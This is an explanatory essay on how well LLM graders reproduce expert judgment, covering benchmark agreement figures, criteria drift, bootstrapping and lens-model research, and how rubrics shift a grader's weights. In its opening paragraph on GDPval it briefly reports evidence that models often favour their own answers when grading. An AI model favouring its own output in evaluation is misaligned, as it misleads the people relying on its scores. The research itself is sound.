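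GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Because the measure gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other doesn't, a coin flip would score 50%. The grader's margin over chance was therefore about three-quarters of the experts' margin. It did worse on work by capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models often favour their own answers. GDPval is only indirect evidence about written reasons, since its grader compares whole pieces of work instead of checking rubric items. Patwardhan and colleagues describe using the experts' justifications to analyse why models lost.

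Both benchmarks have successors. OpenAI's *HealthBench Professional* uses conversations that physicians had with ChatGPT, and at least three physicians write and adjudicate each rubric in three phases. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it and a version of GDPval among the company's current evaluations. Other developers have also compared graders with experts in new fields. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three models with three financial analysts on 4,052 verdicts about research reports. *BLUEX v2* (2026) used 200 verdicts on answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, also tested its graders on 52 of the original English cases.

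| Benchmark | Measure | Grader with expert | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Agreement | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Agreement, half credit for ties | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *PRBench*, best grader | Kappa | .61 | .59 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Kappa | .69 | .62 |
| *BLUEX v2* | Kappa | .69 and .64 | .82 |
| *JHealthBench-L*, English cases | Macro F1 | .67 | .73 |

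In the three benchmarks that report kappa, the graders' figures all fall between .61 and .69, while the experts' range from .59 to .82. The graders look as good as experts where the experts disagree a lot, and worse where the experts agree closely. Three benchmarks in different fields can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to read the last two columns together before concluding, as developers often do from such figures, that a grader is about as good as another expert.

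The graders also err in different directions. The grader in *BLUEX v2* was too lenient, while all nine candidate graders for *JHealthBench-L* were stricter than the physicians' adjudicated verdicts.

Except for GDPval, these comparisons test only whether the grader reads each cue as the expert does, not whether the points assigned to the items match how the expert would weigh them. The prescribing studies found the larger errors in the weights. A HealthBench grader could agree with a physician on every item and still rank two answers in the opposite order from the physician's overall judgment.

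*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) comes closer to testing the whole judgment, because its experts wrote their own rubrics before seeing the automatically generated one. Their rubrics averaged 10.7 items, and two experts' rubrics for the same task differed by 3.6 items. Automated and human scores had a correlation of .54 and were within ten percentage points of each other in 40% of comparisons, while two humans' scores were that close in 46.7%. The analysis covers only ten sets of cases, but it suggests that much of the agreement in other benchmarks depends on giving everyone the same rubric.

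### Whether the grader follows the wording

Inspecting and correcting a written standard is useful only if the model's verdicts depend on it. Some of the evidence is encouraging. *RubricsTree* (2026) breaks the evaluation of health assistants into a tree of yes-or-no items. Six experts who had not helped write the items judged the same answers as the grader. Kappa between their judgments and the grader's was .787, compared with .431 for a grader that applied general principles to each answer as a whole.

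In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues found that instructions distilled from expert annotators helped large models much more than small ones. The models scored automatically written reports of oil and gas drilling against reference texts. One prompt asked for a simple score, and a longer one gave the experts' instructions as eight weighted items, with half of the weight on whether the main drilling operation matched. Models with at least 70 billion parameters could keep track of the technical constraints, but smaller ones misapplied the weights, so the detailed prompt made their errors worse. Benzine and colleagues also recommend that the model score only the separate items and ordinary software do the arithmetic.

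*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested how much graders depend on a rubric's wording by reversing its meaning and changing nothing else. The test used 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with candidate answers from two families of open models, Gemma and LLaMA. A grader that followed the rubric should have reversed its verdict every time, but one from the Gemma family did so in 16.8% of cases and one from the LLaMA family in 32.2%. Another small model wrote the reversed rubrics, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers inspected a sample by hand. Faulty rubrics are unlikely to explain so large a shortfall. A grader that ignores a reversed rubric can agree with experts only when its default verdicts happen to match theirs, and correcting the rubric won't help when they don't.

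### Standards that change during grading

Asking experts for reasons beside each verdict leads them to change their minds, an effect that asking for weights afterwards may hide. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this "criteria drift". In the study, nine people who build products with language models used a tool called EvalGen on a task in which a model picked out names from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested standards, and the participants marked outputs as good or bad. The tool then wrote several automated checks for each standard and kept the ones that best matched the marks.

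Five participants wanted to add standards when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted standards they already had. Two of them, for example, began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. Another participant could not decide whether a name taken from a hashtag should count and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need standards to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to find out what their standards are. They conclude that nobody can settle the standards completely before looking at outputs.

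Drift can mean that experts' standards are unstable and that their written reasons are reactions to the outputs they happened to see. When participants changed their standard from "all" to "most" proper nouns, they moved it towards what the model was already producing. With a better model, they might have kept the strict version. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes and asks whether they were real changes of standard or overfitting to particular outputs. It considers them more worrying in experts, who are supposed to have standards already, than in ordinary users, who may reasonably discover what they want by looking at outputs.

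Supporters of the method see drift as a way to correct incomplete standards. An expert does not have to recall every standard unprompted, because a case that violates one will bring it to mind. This partly answers the objection that experts know more than they can tell. Two of Shankar and colleagues' participants chose to grade before writing any standards, and both found it useful. One discovered rules missing from the original instructions. At Honeycomb, Carter noticed while reading the grader's critiques that he had been inconsistent about some borderline queries. Husain has seen this repeatedly and counts it among the main benefits of the process.

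If review repairs the standards, changes to them should become rarer with each round, and experts who regrade old cases without seeing their earlier verdicts should become more consistent. If the standards are unstable, each new batch of outputs should bring new changes. The EvalGen study doesn't show which interpretation is right, because participants graded for ten minutes at most and only three of the nine returned for another round. A developer can get some evidence by relabeling. Chrome for Developers suggests that a lone expert relabel a random tenth of the cases a week later, and treats disagreement with the first labels as a sign that the rubric isn't stable.

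Consistent marks can also be misleading. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier marks, though they no longer believed it was bad. A grader tuned to those marks would have reproduced a standard the participant had given up.

### How one team revised its rubric

Developers don't always have time for repeated review. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues followed a university team for 12 weeks in summer 2025 as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Szymanski joined the team and observed its work for about 70 hours.

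The three developers wrote the first rubric themselves from general advice they found online, and soon decided it was too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts. The experts edited the draft, read some of the chatbot's answers next to an LLM grader's scores, and found scores they disagreed with. They clarified the wording, adjusted the scales and added context. But they could not rerun the grader to see whether an edit had changed its scores, and Szymanski and colleagues report that the revisions remained minor. Trying out the chatbot led to no major changes either. Several experts had trouble remembering to judge the rubric rather than the chatbot, and one would have liked to see the rubric in advance.

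Next the team asked experts to score answers with the finished rubric, so it could compare their scores with the grader's. Reading whole conversations and justifying every rating was too tedious for the experts, so the developers took over, believing the workshops had taught them how an expert would score. They tried different prompts until the grader's rankings came closer to the experts' and developers' manual scores. They also questioned the value of any rubric item on which most answers got full marks, since it could not help tell two models apart.

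This case involves a single team with a small budget, and the workshops may have changed little because the draft was already sound. But it shows how an "expert" rubric can come to depend on other people's judgment. Developers supplied the first draft and many of the scores used to tune the grader. Because they wanted to distinguish between two models, they could also remove an item that experts thought essential if both models satisfied it.

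### What agreement after revision can show

When a developer revises a grader's prompt to match an expert's verdicts, the final agreement doesn't show that the expert's written reasons were accurate. Suppose an expert writes that a good answer must be clear, but passes unclear answers whenever the facts are right. The first grader fails those answers. The developer notices the disagreements and adds a sentence telling the model to put accuracy first. Agreement rises, and the new sentence is easy to read and check, but it came from the expert's decisions rather than their written reasons. The expert's account was wrong, as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted, and nobody could tell that from the finished grader.

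Examples in the prompt have a similar effect. Carter's critiques came with his verdicts, so the model could learn from either. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on chemistry exams, adding five example answers with correct verdicts raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% without changing the rubric. Of 819 decisions, the examples corrected 54 and made 32 correct ones wrong. *Xpertbench* (2026) deliberately combines the two sources, giving its grader 15 to 40 weighted rubric items per task and expert assessments as examples. EvalGen relied on decisions even more heavily, since it chose between checks by how well they matched the user's marks.

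The expert's judgment may also shift towards the grader's. Carter saw the grader's critiques and verdicts in the spreadsheet where he entered his own, and he said that reading them changed how he thought about some cases. Part of the final 90% agreement may therefore come from the grader's explanations persuading Carter. The same could happen when developers follow Chrome for Developers' suggestion to save time by having a model draft labels and rationales for experts to correct.

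None of this is a defect for someone who only needs a working grader. The method is meant to combine what experts say with what they decide. A high score on new cases is good evidence that this combination works on cases of that kind, but poor evidence that experts can describe their judgment. To test the description alone, a developer would have to write the prompt from it, leave out example verdicts, and make no changes after seeing the expert's decisions.

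*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested part of this by clarifying rubrics without using human verdicts to guide the changes. Different LLM graders then agreed with one another more often, but they agreed with humans no more than before. The clearer wording reduced differences in how the graders interpreted the rubric but didn't bring their interpretations closer to what people wanted.

Another safeguard is to check a grader against experts who did not help write the rubric. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three such experts, all senior physicians, judged 159 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts or one another's. The grader passed if its macro F1 was at least as high as the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the 95% confidence interval around its score included the physicians' average. A developer could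 more easily meet the second condition by testing fewer answers, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval.

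## The view that a consistent model should improve on the expert

A grader that matched an expert's every verdict would also repeat the verdicts the expert gave when tired or distracted. On this view, when a judgment is meant to predict an outcome, developers should aim for good predictions rather than perfect agreement with the expert. A model that applies the expert's policy the same way every time should predict better than the expert does. *Bias in human judgement under uncertainty?* (Ayton and Pascoe, 1995) describes a similar choice for designers of expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. Designers have to model the expert's biases if they want to replicate the decisions, but should try to eliminate those biases if they want accurate decisions.

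The best-known evidence comes from formulas that researchers fitted to past outcomes. Developers of LLM graders often have no outcomes to fit, so models fitted only to an expert's own judgments are a closer comparison. Those models also tend to predict better than the expert, but usually by less.

### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether clinicians predicted better by using everything they knew about a patient or by putting the data into a formula. *On ignoring scientific evidence* (Hogarth, 2006) reports that Meehl reviewed about 20 studies and found the formulas superior. The formulas either did better than the clinicians or tied with them. Meehl had scored one study in the clinicians' favour, but Grove and Meehl corrected it to a tie in *Comparative Efficiency of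 Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

Many clinicians were outraged. Their most persistent spokesman, Robert Holt, argued that the comparisons were unfair because researchers had tested the formulas on new cases after fitting them, while the clinicians had no similar chance to check and refine their methods. He also pointed out that human judgment is essential in some phases of clinical prediction. This point limits what Meehl's result covers but doesn't contradict it. People have to choose the cues for a formula and often have to read them, and Meehl compared ways of combining the cues afterwards.

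Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction, which combines the data by a fixed rule, was on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians' predictions. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The two were about equally accurate in the rest. Mechanical prediction kept its advantage whether the clinicians were doctors or psychologists, beginners or experienced. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, report that later reviews of counselling and political forecasting came to similar conclusions.

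Some apparent exceptions depend on the test conditions. In one well-known experiment, laypeople predicted whether defendants would reoffend as accurately as an algorithm did. Lin, Jung and colleagues got almost the same result under similar conditions in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), but algorithms beat people in three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants weren't told after each prediction whether they had been right. Experts who grade essays or proposals seldom get such feedback either.

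A formula fitted to outcomes has two advantages over an expert. It learns its weights from the outcomes, and it applies them consistently. Comparisons like Meehl's cannot separate these advantages. Kaufmann and Wittmann count his book as the first review of bootstrapping models, but a formula that learned its weights from patients' outcomes does not model the clinician's judgment. To measure the benefit of consistency alone, researchers have to use a formula with the expert's own weights.

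### Models of the experts themselves

Goldberg (1970) ran the standard test of this idea in *Man versus Model of Man*. He used data Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Each patient had filled in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that yields a profile of 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the profiles and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl had chosen the task because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, so a weighted sum of the scores should have done badly.

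Goldberg fitted a regression to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then correlated both the ratings and the regression's predictions with the diagnoses.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | .14 |
| Typical psychologist | .28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | .31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | .35 |
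| Most accurate psychologist | .39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | .43 |
| Simple formula using five of the scores | .44 |
| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses | .46 |

The model was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 pairs, and the psychologist was never much better. Goldberg also fitted the models to 86 of the profiles and tested them on the remaining 775, where they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

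But the typical gain was only .03. The best weighted sum reached .46, so most of the typical psychologist's shortfall came from unsuitable weights, which the model kept. Small samples reduce the gain further. At the site where the psychologists were most accurate, models fitted to all 200 profiles gained .05 on average, but models fitted to 33 profiles gained only .01. Husain starts with about 30 examples when he builds an LLM grader. A regression with 11 cues would learn little from so few, although a language model can also use the expert's written critiques.

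Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings raised the correlation to .35, a larger gain than modelling one of them gave. A model of the average did slightly worse, at .33. Averaging cancels errors that differ from one psychologist to the next, so a model of the average has little inconsistency left to remove, but it still discards any valid knowledge the psychologists share that a weighted sum cannot express. Goldberg noted that averaging takes more of the experts' time, because every expert has to judge every case, while an expert who has been modelled is free to do other work.

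Yntema and Torgerson noticed the effect before Goldberg, who described their 1961 experiment. In it, people learned to judge figures by size, shape and colour. The correct answer depended on combinations of these cues, so no weighted sum could reproduce it exactly. After long practice with feedback on all 180 combinations, one participant's judgments correlated .84 with the correct answers. A weighted sum fitted to those judgments correlated .89 with the correct answers.

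Yntema and Torgerson also imagined people telling a computer how they wanted decisions made and then leaving it to make them. This is closer to an LLM grader than to Goldberg's method, since the computer would be given the person's stated policy. Their experiment didn't test the idea, because the model's weights came from the participant's judgments.

Robyn Dawes applied the method to a decision with practical consequences in *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions* (1971). The admissions committee of a psychology department had rated applicants, and the faculty later rated how well 111 of them were doing as graduate students. The committee's ratings correlated .19 with the faculty's, and a model of the committee correlated .25. The faculty could rate only applicants good enough to be admitted, which probably lowered both correlations. The model's gain of .06 still left most of the differences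 between students unpredicted.

### Why consistency helps

The lens model equation shows where these gains come from. A model of the expert is itself a weighted sum of the cues, so its R_s is 1 and its correlation with the outcome is G × R_e. Subtracting the expert's own achievement gives the model's advantage:

G × R_e × (1 − R_s) − C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

The first part is the model's gain from following the weighted sum exactly, and the second is its loss of valid knowledge. For the admissions officer described earlier, whose R_s is .75, the gain is .72 × .25, or .18, and the loss is about .08. The difference, about .10, is the model's lead over the officer (.72 to .62).

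The officer has a C of .20 and would need a C of about .45 to match the model. The required C is lower when the task is less predictable. In Goldberg's data, the cues predicted the diagnosis with an R_e of only .46, so the typical psychologist would have needed a C of about .13 to match the model, but had a C of .08.

At one of Goldberg's seven sites, the psychologists outperformed their models, .20 to .13. Their weights suited the patients poorly, with a G of .24, so applying them consistently helped little. Their C of .19 was the highest at any site, which means their judgments also drew on useful knowledge that the weights didn't cover. A model of an expert like this keeps the poor weights without the other knowledge.

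The model can improve on the expert even without day-to-day lapses to remove, since a low R_s can also reflect a rule that the expert applies consistently but that is not a weighted sum. Ignoring that rule improves the model's judgments if the rule is unrelated to the outcome, but if the rule helps predict the outcome, it raises C and the model may do worse than the expert.

### How large the gain is

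In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981), Colin Camerer worked out when a model should outperform the expert. He also reviewed the evidence and concluded that the method works well across many types of task. The equation implies that a model gains most when the cues predict the outcome well, the expert's judgments differ greatly from the weighted sum of the cues, and that sum leaves out little valid knowledge.

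Karelaia and Hogarth tested those conditions on their much larger collection of lens-model studies. The models' estimated correlation with the outcomes averaged .64, compared with .55 for the people they copied. The models' estimated advantage was larger when people had little expertise, had no opportunity to learn the task, or received the cues ready-made, and smaller when the cues correlated strongly with one another.

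These averages probably overstate how well the models perform. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated each model's correlation as G × R_e from the published figures, and they acknowledged that only new cases can properly test a model. Many of the experiments they collected didn't report C, so they set it to zero, which assumes that the participants knew nothing valid beyond the weighted sum. They considered this reasonable for artificial tasks, where the experimenter decides how the outcome depends on the cues. The assumption is less safe for experts at work.

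Kaufmann and Wittmann came closer to ordinary working conditions by excluding studies in which people received feedback or had a chance to learn. Across 52 tasks, they found an average gain of .07, with a 95% confidence interval from .01 to .13. The gain was .12 for novices, mostly students, and .03 for experts. The interval for experts ran from −.07 to .10, so their true average could be zero or slightly negative. Kaufmann and Wittmann state that the models did better than people on 42 of the tasks, but in the values they list, the models did better on 35, worse on 11 and the same on six.

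They found a larger gain, .23, in a subset of studies after correcting for measurement error. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* likewise concluded that uncorrected figures understate what bootstrapping can achieve. Such corrections estimate how well the models would do if measurement were perfect. Developers have to work with imperfectly measured cues and judgments, so the uncorrected .03 is the more realistic guide to how much modelling an expert will add.

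Such a small average gain doesn't justify expecting a model of any particular expert to outperform that expert. But it suggests that replacing an expert with a model usually reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. Goldberg considered this enough to favour the model in many settings, because experts' time is expensive.

### Facts that the cues miss

Meehl himself described the classic case for overruling a formula. If a formula correctly gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should still ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare to have its own weight in the formula, but when it occurs it outweighs all the other cues.

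In the lens model, recognising broken legs raises an expert's C, but overruling the formula helps only if the expert is right about which cases are exceptions. An expert who overrules it once in 20 cases and is always right will beat it, while one who overrules it in every third case and is usually wrong will do worse than the formula alone. The average C in the lens-model studies was only .05, which suggests that most people gained little from knowledge outside the listed cues. However, many of those studies gave participants only a sheet of scores, so there were no broken legs to find.

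Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged .13 when people had to read the cues for themselves, compared with .03 when researchers supplied the values. They took this to mean that people were using information missing from the researchers' models. An expert who reads a whole proposal may pick up much that a list of cue scores omits, so Goldberg's results may overstate how much a model would improve on that expert.

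Some cues become data only when an expert reads them. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, three pathologists scored nine features of each biopsy slide from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of the disease. A statistical model that combined their scores predicted patients' survival time better than their severity ratings did. Hogarth points out that the model depended on the pathologists because nobody had another way to measure the features. Einhorn called the arrangement "expert measurement and mechanical combination". The pathologists nevertheless felt that the study unfairly condemned their abilities.

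Copying the pathologists' weights did not improve predictions, and Kaufmann and Wittmann list the gain from bootstrapping in this study as −.01. The pathologists read the slides well enough to support a good prediction, but applying their weights consistently was no better than how they combined the readings themselves. A developer with a similar expert would do better to keep the expert's cue readings and estimate new weights from outcomes, if outcome data are available.

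An LLM grader reads the full text of a case, so it could notice that an otherwise excellent essay is plagiarised even if the rubric doesn't mention plagiarism. The broken-leg objection is therefore weaker against an LLM grader than against a regression. But a grader that can go beyond its rubric can also find exceptions that don't exist. Developers can check for this by taking the cases where the grader's verdict differs from a plain sum of its item scores and seeing which was closer to the outcome.

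### Bail judges and a model of their decisions

The largest test of these ideas comes from courts. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. By law, the judge must consider the risk that the defendant won't return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict that risk, using records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013.

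The algorithm's decisions cannot be compared directly with the judges' because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues instead relied on some judges releasing more people than others, although they see similar defendants. They started with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, because those defendants' behaviour was on record, and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. They then compared the results. They matched the rates because a judge could otherwise look accurate by jailing nearly everyone.

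In their simulation of a citywide policy, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates.

Kleinberg and colleagues then trained another algorithm on the judges' release decisions and used it to rank defendants by how likely judges were to release them. Judges see things that the records omit, such as a defendant's manner in court. If this extra information helped, the judges should have beaten a model that lacked it. The model beat the judges by a wide margin, so Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the extra information had mostly added noise.

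This is strong evidence for bootstrapping, and it comes from experienced professionals making real decisions. However, the algorithm learned from many judges at once, which isn't quite the same as modelling one expert. Part of its advantage may come from averaging out differences between judges, as with Goldberg's 29 psychologists.

Making the judges' decisions more consistent would not have corrected their systematic mistakes. Mullainathan, who also worked on the bail study, distinguishes noise, such as one judge treating similar cases differently from day to day, from systematic mistakes, such as releasing many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. The judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the outcome-trained algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. A model trained on the judges' decisions would learn to classify many of these defendants as safe, and only the algorithm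 trained on outcomes had the information to correct that mistake.

### When the outcome is a poor measure

Judges may care about more than missed court dates, such as the chance of a violent crime, so a model could predict the recorded outcome better than they do and still make worse decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that their algorithm could also reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime. Most studies of bootstrapping don't check for this.

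The seriousness of the problem depends on the kind of error. If an outcome measure contains only random error, it lowers the expert's and the model's correlations in the same proportion, so the gap between them shrinks but their order stays the same. A systematic error can reverse the order. Suppose faculty members give higher ratings to students with high test scores, whatever the quality of their research. A model that relies heavily on test scores will then appear more accurate than an expert who looks for research ability, even if the expert is the better judge of it.

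Kaufmann and Wittmann sorted their tasks by type of outcome. The average gain was .08 for objective outcomes, such as bankruptcies or share prices, and .03 when the outcome was another person's judgment. The .03 comes from only four tasks, and its confidence interval includes .08, so the difference may be due to chance. But developers of LLM graders mostly work with human judgments as outcomes, or with no outcomes at all. If the only standard is the expert's own verdict, no test can show that a grader has improved on the expert.

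### What an LLM grader keeps from the expert

Bootstrapping uses weights inferred from an expert's judgments, so it can remove inconsistency but cannot improve the weights. A grader built from the expert's stated reasons may be just as consistent but use different weights, and whether it does better or worse than bootstrapping depends on how good those weights are.

The lens model gives a rough estimate of how well a grader that applies an expert's stated weights to the cues will predict the outcome. The grader's correlation with the outcome is R_e multiplied by its correlation with the best weighted sum of the cues. For the admissions officer, R_e is .80. If a grader using the officer's stated weights produces scores that correlate .85 with the best weighted sum across the applicants, it predicts grades at .68, which is better than the officer (.62) but worse than the captured policy (.72).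 If the scores correlate only .70, it predicts grades at .56, which is worse than the officer. The grader matches the officer when its correlation with the best weighted sum is about .78.

An expert's description can therefore be inaccurate and still produce a grader that outperforms the expert. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* reports that weighted sums beat clinical intuition even when the weights were chosen intuitively, taken from a model of the clinician, or set equal for every cue. The weights experts state can also be better than those inferred from their judgments. Evans and colleagues suspected this of the family doctors, who seemed to know more about risk factors than they managed to apply.

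In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) argue that researchers who model experts in AI systems need several techniques, not just self-reports. But the study they cite for this is the small 1972 investment experiment by Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman.

Giving a language model an expert's policy also doesn't by itself make it consistent. A regression always gives the same answer for the same cues, but an LLM grader may give different verdicts when it runs twice or when someone rewords the prompt. Averaging several runs reduces the random part of this variation, much as averaging reduced the psychologists' errors. It doesn't correct errors from a cue that the model misinterprets the same way every time.

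Developers who measure only a grader's agreement with the expert can miss an improvement or even undo it. The captured policy agrees with the admissions officer at only .75, but it predicts grades at .72, while a perfect copy of the officer would predict them at .62. Revising a grader to reproduce more of the officer's verdicts could therefore make its predictions worse.

Neither approach is designed to remove a bias that the expert holds consistently. Suppose the officer always marks down applicants from small rural schools, even though they do as well as anyone else. Regression treats the penalty as part of the officer's policy, so the model applies it to every such applicant. A grader built from the officer's stated reasons will apply it too if the officer believes it is justified and says so. If the officer never mentions it, the grader may not pick up the bias, but examples of the officer's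 verdicts in the prompt could introduce it.

Adding experts helps only with biases that differ between them. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser (1965) that when experts share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of their decisions will also weight it badly. Agreement among the experts would make such a bias harder to notice. Finding it requires evidence other than their judgments, such as the college grades of the applicants from rural schools.

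## The view that the language model supplies its own priorities

Many rubrics contain neither the weights an expert states nor the weights estimated from the expert's verdicts. They list what a good answer should have but don't specify how much accuracy is worth giving up for clarity, so the grader has to settle that whenever the two conflict. On this view, a language model does so by applying its own priorities, and the grader then follows neither the expert's stated policy nor the captured one. In *TASTE*, for example, some models kept rewarding proposals for answering the question.

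*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes such a gap in the grading of an essay from the Thai bar exam. The candidate reached the right answer and worked through a good-faith exception, but never named the section of the law that contains it. One examiner considered the omission decisive and gave the essay 1 point. Two others thought the analysis made up for it and gave 7 and 8. Three LLM graders also noticed the omission, but they scored the essay between the examiners' marks and considered its reasoning acceptable rather than good. People with the same rubric evidently fill its gaps differently too, so a developer needs to know whether a grader fills them as a particular expert would.

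### Shared cue readings, different weights

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated cue reading from weighing. They gave 21 language models 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Each model chose the better response in every pair and also compared the two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. It compared them on one attribute at a time and saw them in both orders. These comparisons took 182.7 million calls to the models.

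The graders mostly agreed on how the responses compared on each attribute, even when they disagreed about which response was better. Two graders agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same response and on 85.9% when they chose different ones. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 graders split 8 to 11 on which was better. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer rated the first more insightful.

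These percentages cover only the clearer comparisons, because Cao and colleagues counted an attribute only if both graders gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. They also left out two graders with a severe bias towards one position. Agreement was much lower on some of the attributes that influenced verdicts most. When graders chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time, but on factual accuracy 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

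Cao and colleagues then captured each grader's policy much as Hoffman had captured people's. They used logistic regression, which suits a choice between two options:

probability of choosing A = σ(b + w_1 d_1 + … + w_87 d_87)

Here d_i records which response the grader thought had more of attribute i, w_i is that attribute's weight, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When Cao and colleagues split the data in half, each grader's weights from the two halves agreed closely, with reliabilities from .911 to .986. Weights from different graders agreed less, with an average correlation of .609. Gemma-4-31B, for example, weighted following instructions above correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness.

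Differences in cue reading could have caused some of this variation, so Cao and colleagues refitted the weights with one common set of cue readings for all graders. The average correlation fell slightly, to .575, and the regressions predicted the graders' choices about as well as before. They also looked for pairs of graders that agreed on every attribute both had read consistently, where there were at least 20 such attributes. These graders still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. This result doesn't depend on a regression, although the graders may have differed on attributes the comparison left out.

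Two developers could therefore give the same rubric to different models, get nearly the same cue readings and end up with different verdicts. A small test with people found a similar pattern: seven raters agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices. The researchers chose the 21 cases and the two or three attributes in each, so these figures don't measure how often people differ in this way.

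Graders from different companies also share some tendencies that people lack. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave four automated graders, three of them LLMs, the same wording for every rubric item. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the four agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For one set of chatbot replies, their average weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was .66 with one another and .31 with people. On six of the seven datasets, all four gave lower average scores than people did.

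Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that rating conventions missing from the wording could produce this pattern. Errors in the human labels could also contribute, and the human raters had worked from different instructions. More expensive models and more reasoning effort did not remove the pattern. Averaging several graders would not remove priorities they share.

### What a rubric changes

If the weights are the problem, a developer can keep a grader's cue readings and replace its weights. For each dataset, Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to the dataset's reference labels on three-quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 graders improved. In one dataset, differences in style made the labels unusually easy to predict. Without that dataset, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points.

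The labels came from people, other AI models and benchmarks, so they do not represent one expert's judgment. Longer responses tended to win in one dataset and lose in another, so no single set of weights could match both. Even with weights fitted to each dataset, the graders disagreed with more than a quarter of the labels.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether a rubric could replace new weights. For each grader and dataset, they took the six attributes with the largest weights in the regression on the labels. One version of the grader judged the responses overall, with the six attributes as a rubric. In the other, a regression combined the grader's existing cue readings on the same attributes. The last two columns of the table compare the grader's fitted weights with the weights that best predict the labels, on a scale where 100 means the two sets are proportional.

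| Grader | Accuracy, no rubric (%) | Accuracy, six-item rubric (%) | Accuracy, six refitted weights (%) | Weight match, no rubric | Weight match, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79 | 66.83 | 68.58 | 58.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74 | 68.14 | 70.94 | 60.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79 | 73.33 | 73.26 | 51.2 | 71.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91 | 68.07 | 70.69 | 69.9 | 71.9 |

The rubric improved every grader, but refitting the weights improved three of them more and the fourth about as much. The rubric made the smallest grader more accurate even though it moved that grader's weights further from their target, so something other than better weights improved its verdicts. All four graders' verdicts were harder to predict from their original cue readings after they received the rubric. The rubric may have changed how they read the cues, or led them to combine the cues in a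 way that a weighted sum cannot express.

Cao and colleagues conclude that a rubric does not directly control a grader's weights. Rubrics may still affect the weights, since the match improved for three of the four graders. The rubric named six items but didn't specify how much each should count, so the experiment can't show how well these graders would follow an instruction to count accuracy double. Benzine and colleagues, however, found that smaller models misapplied the weights in such instructions.

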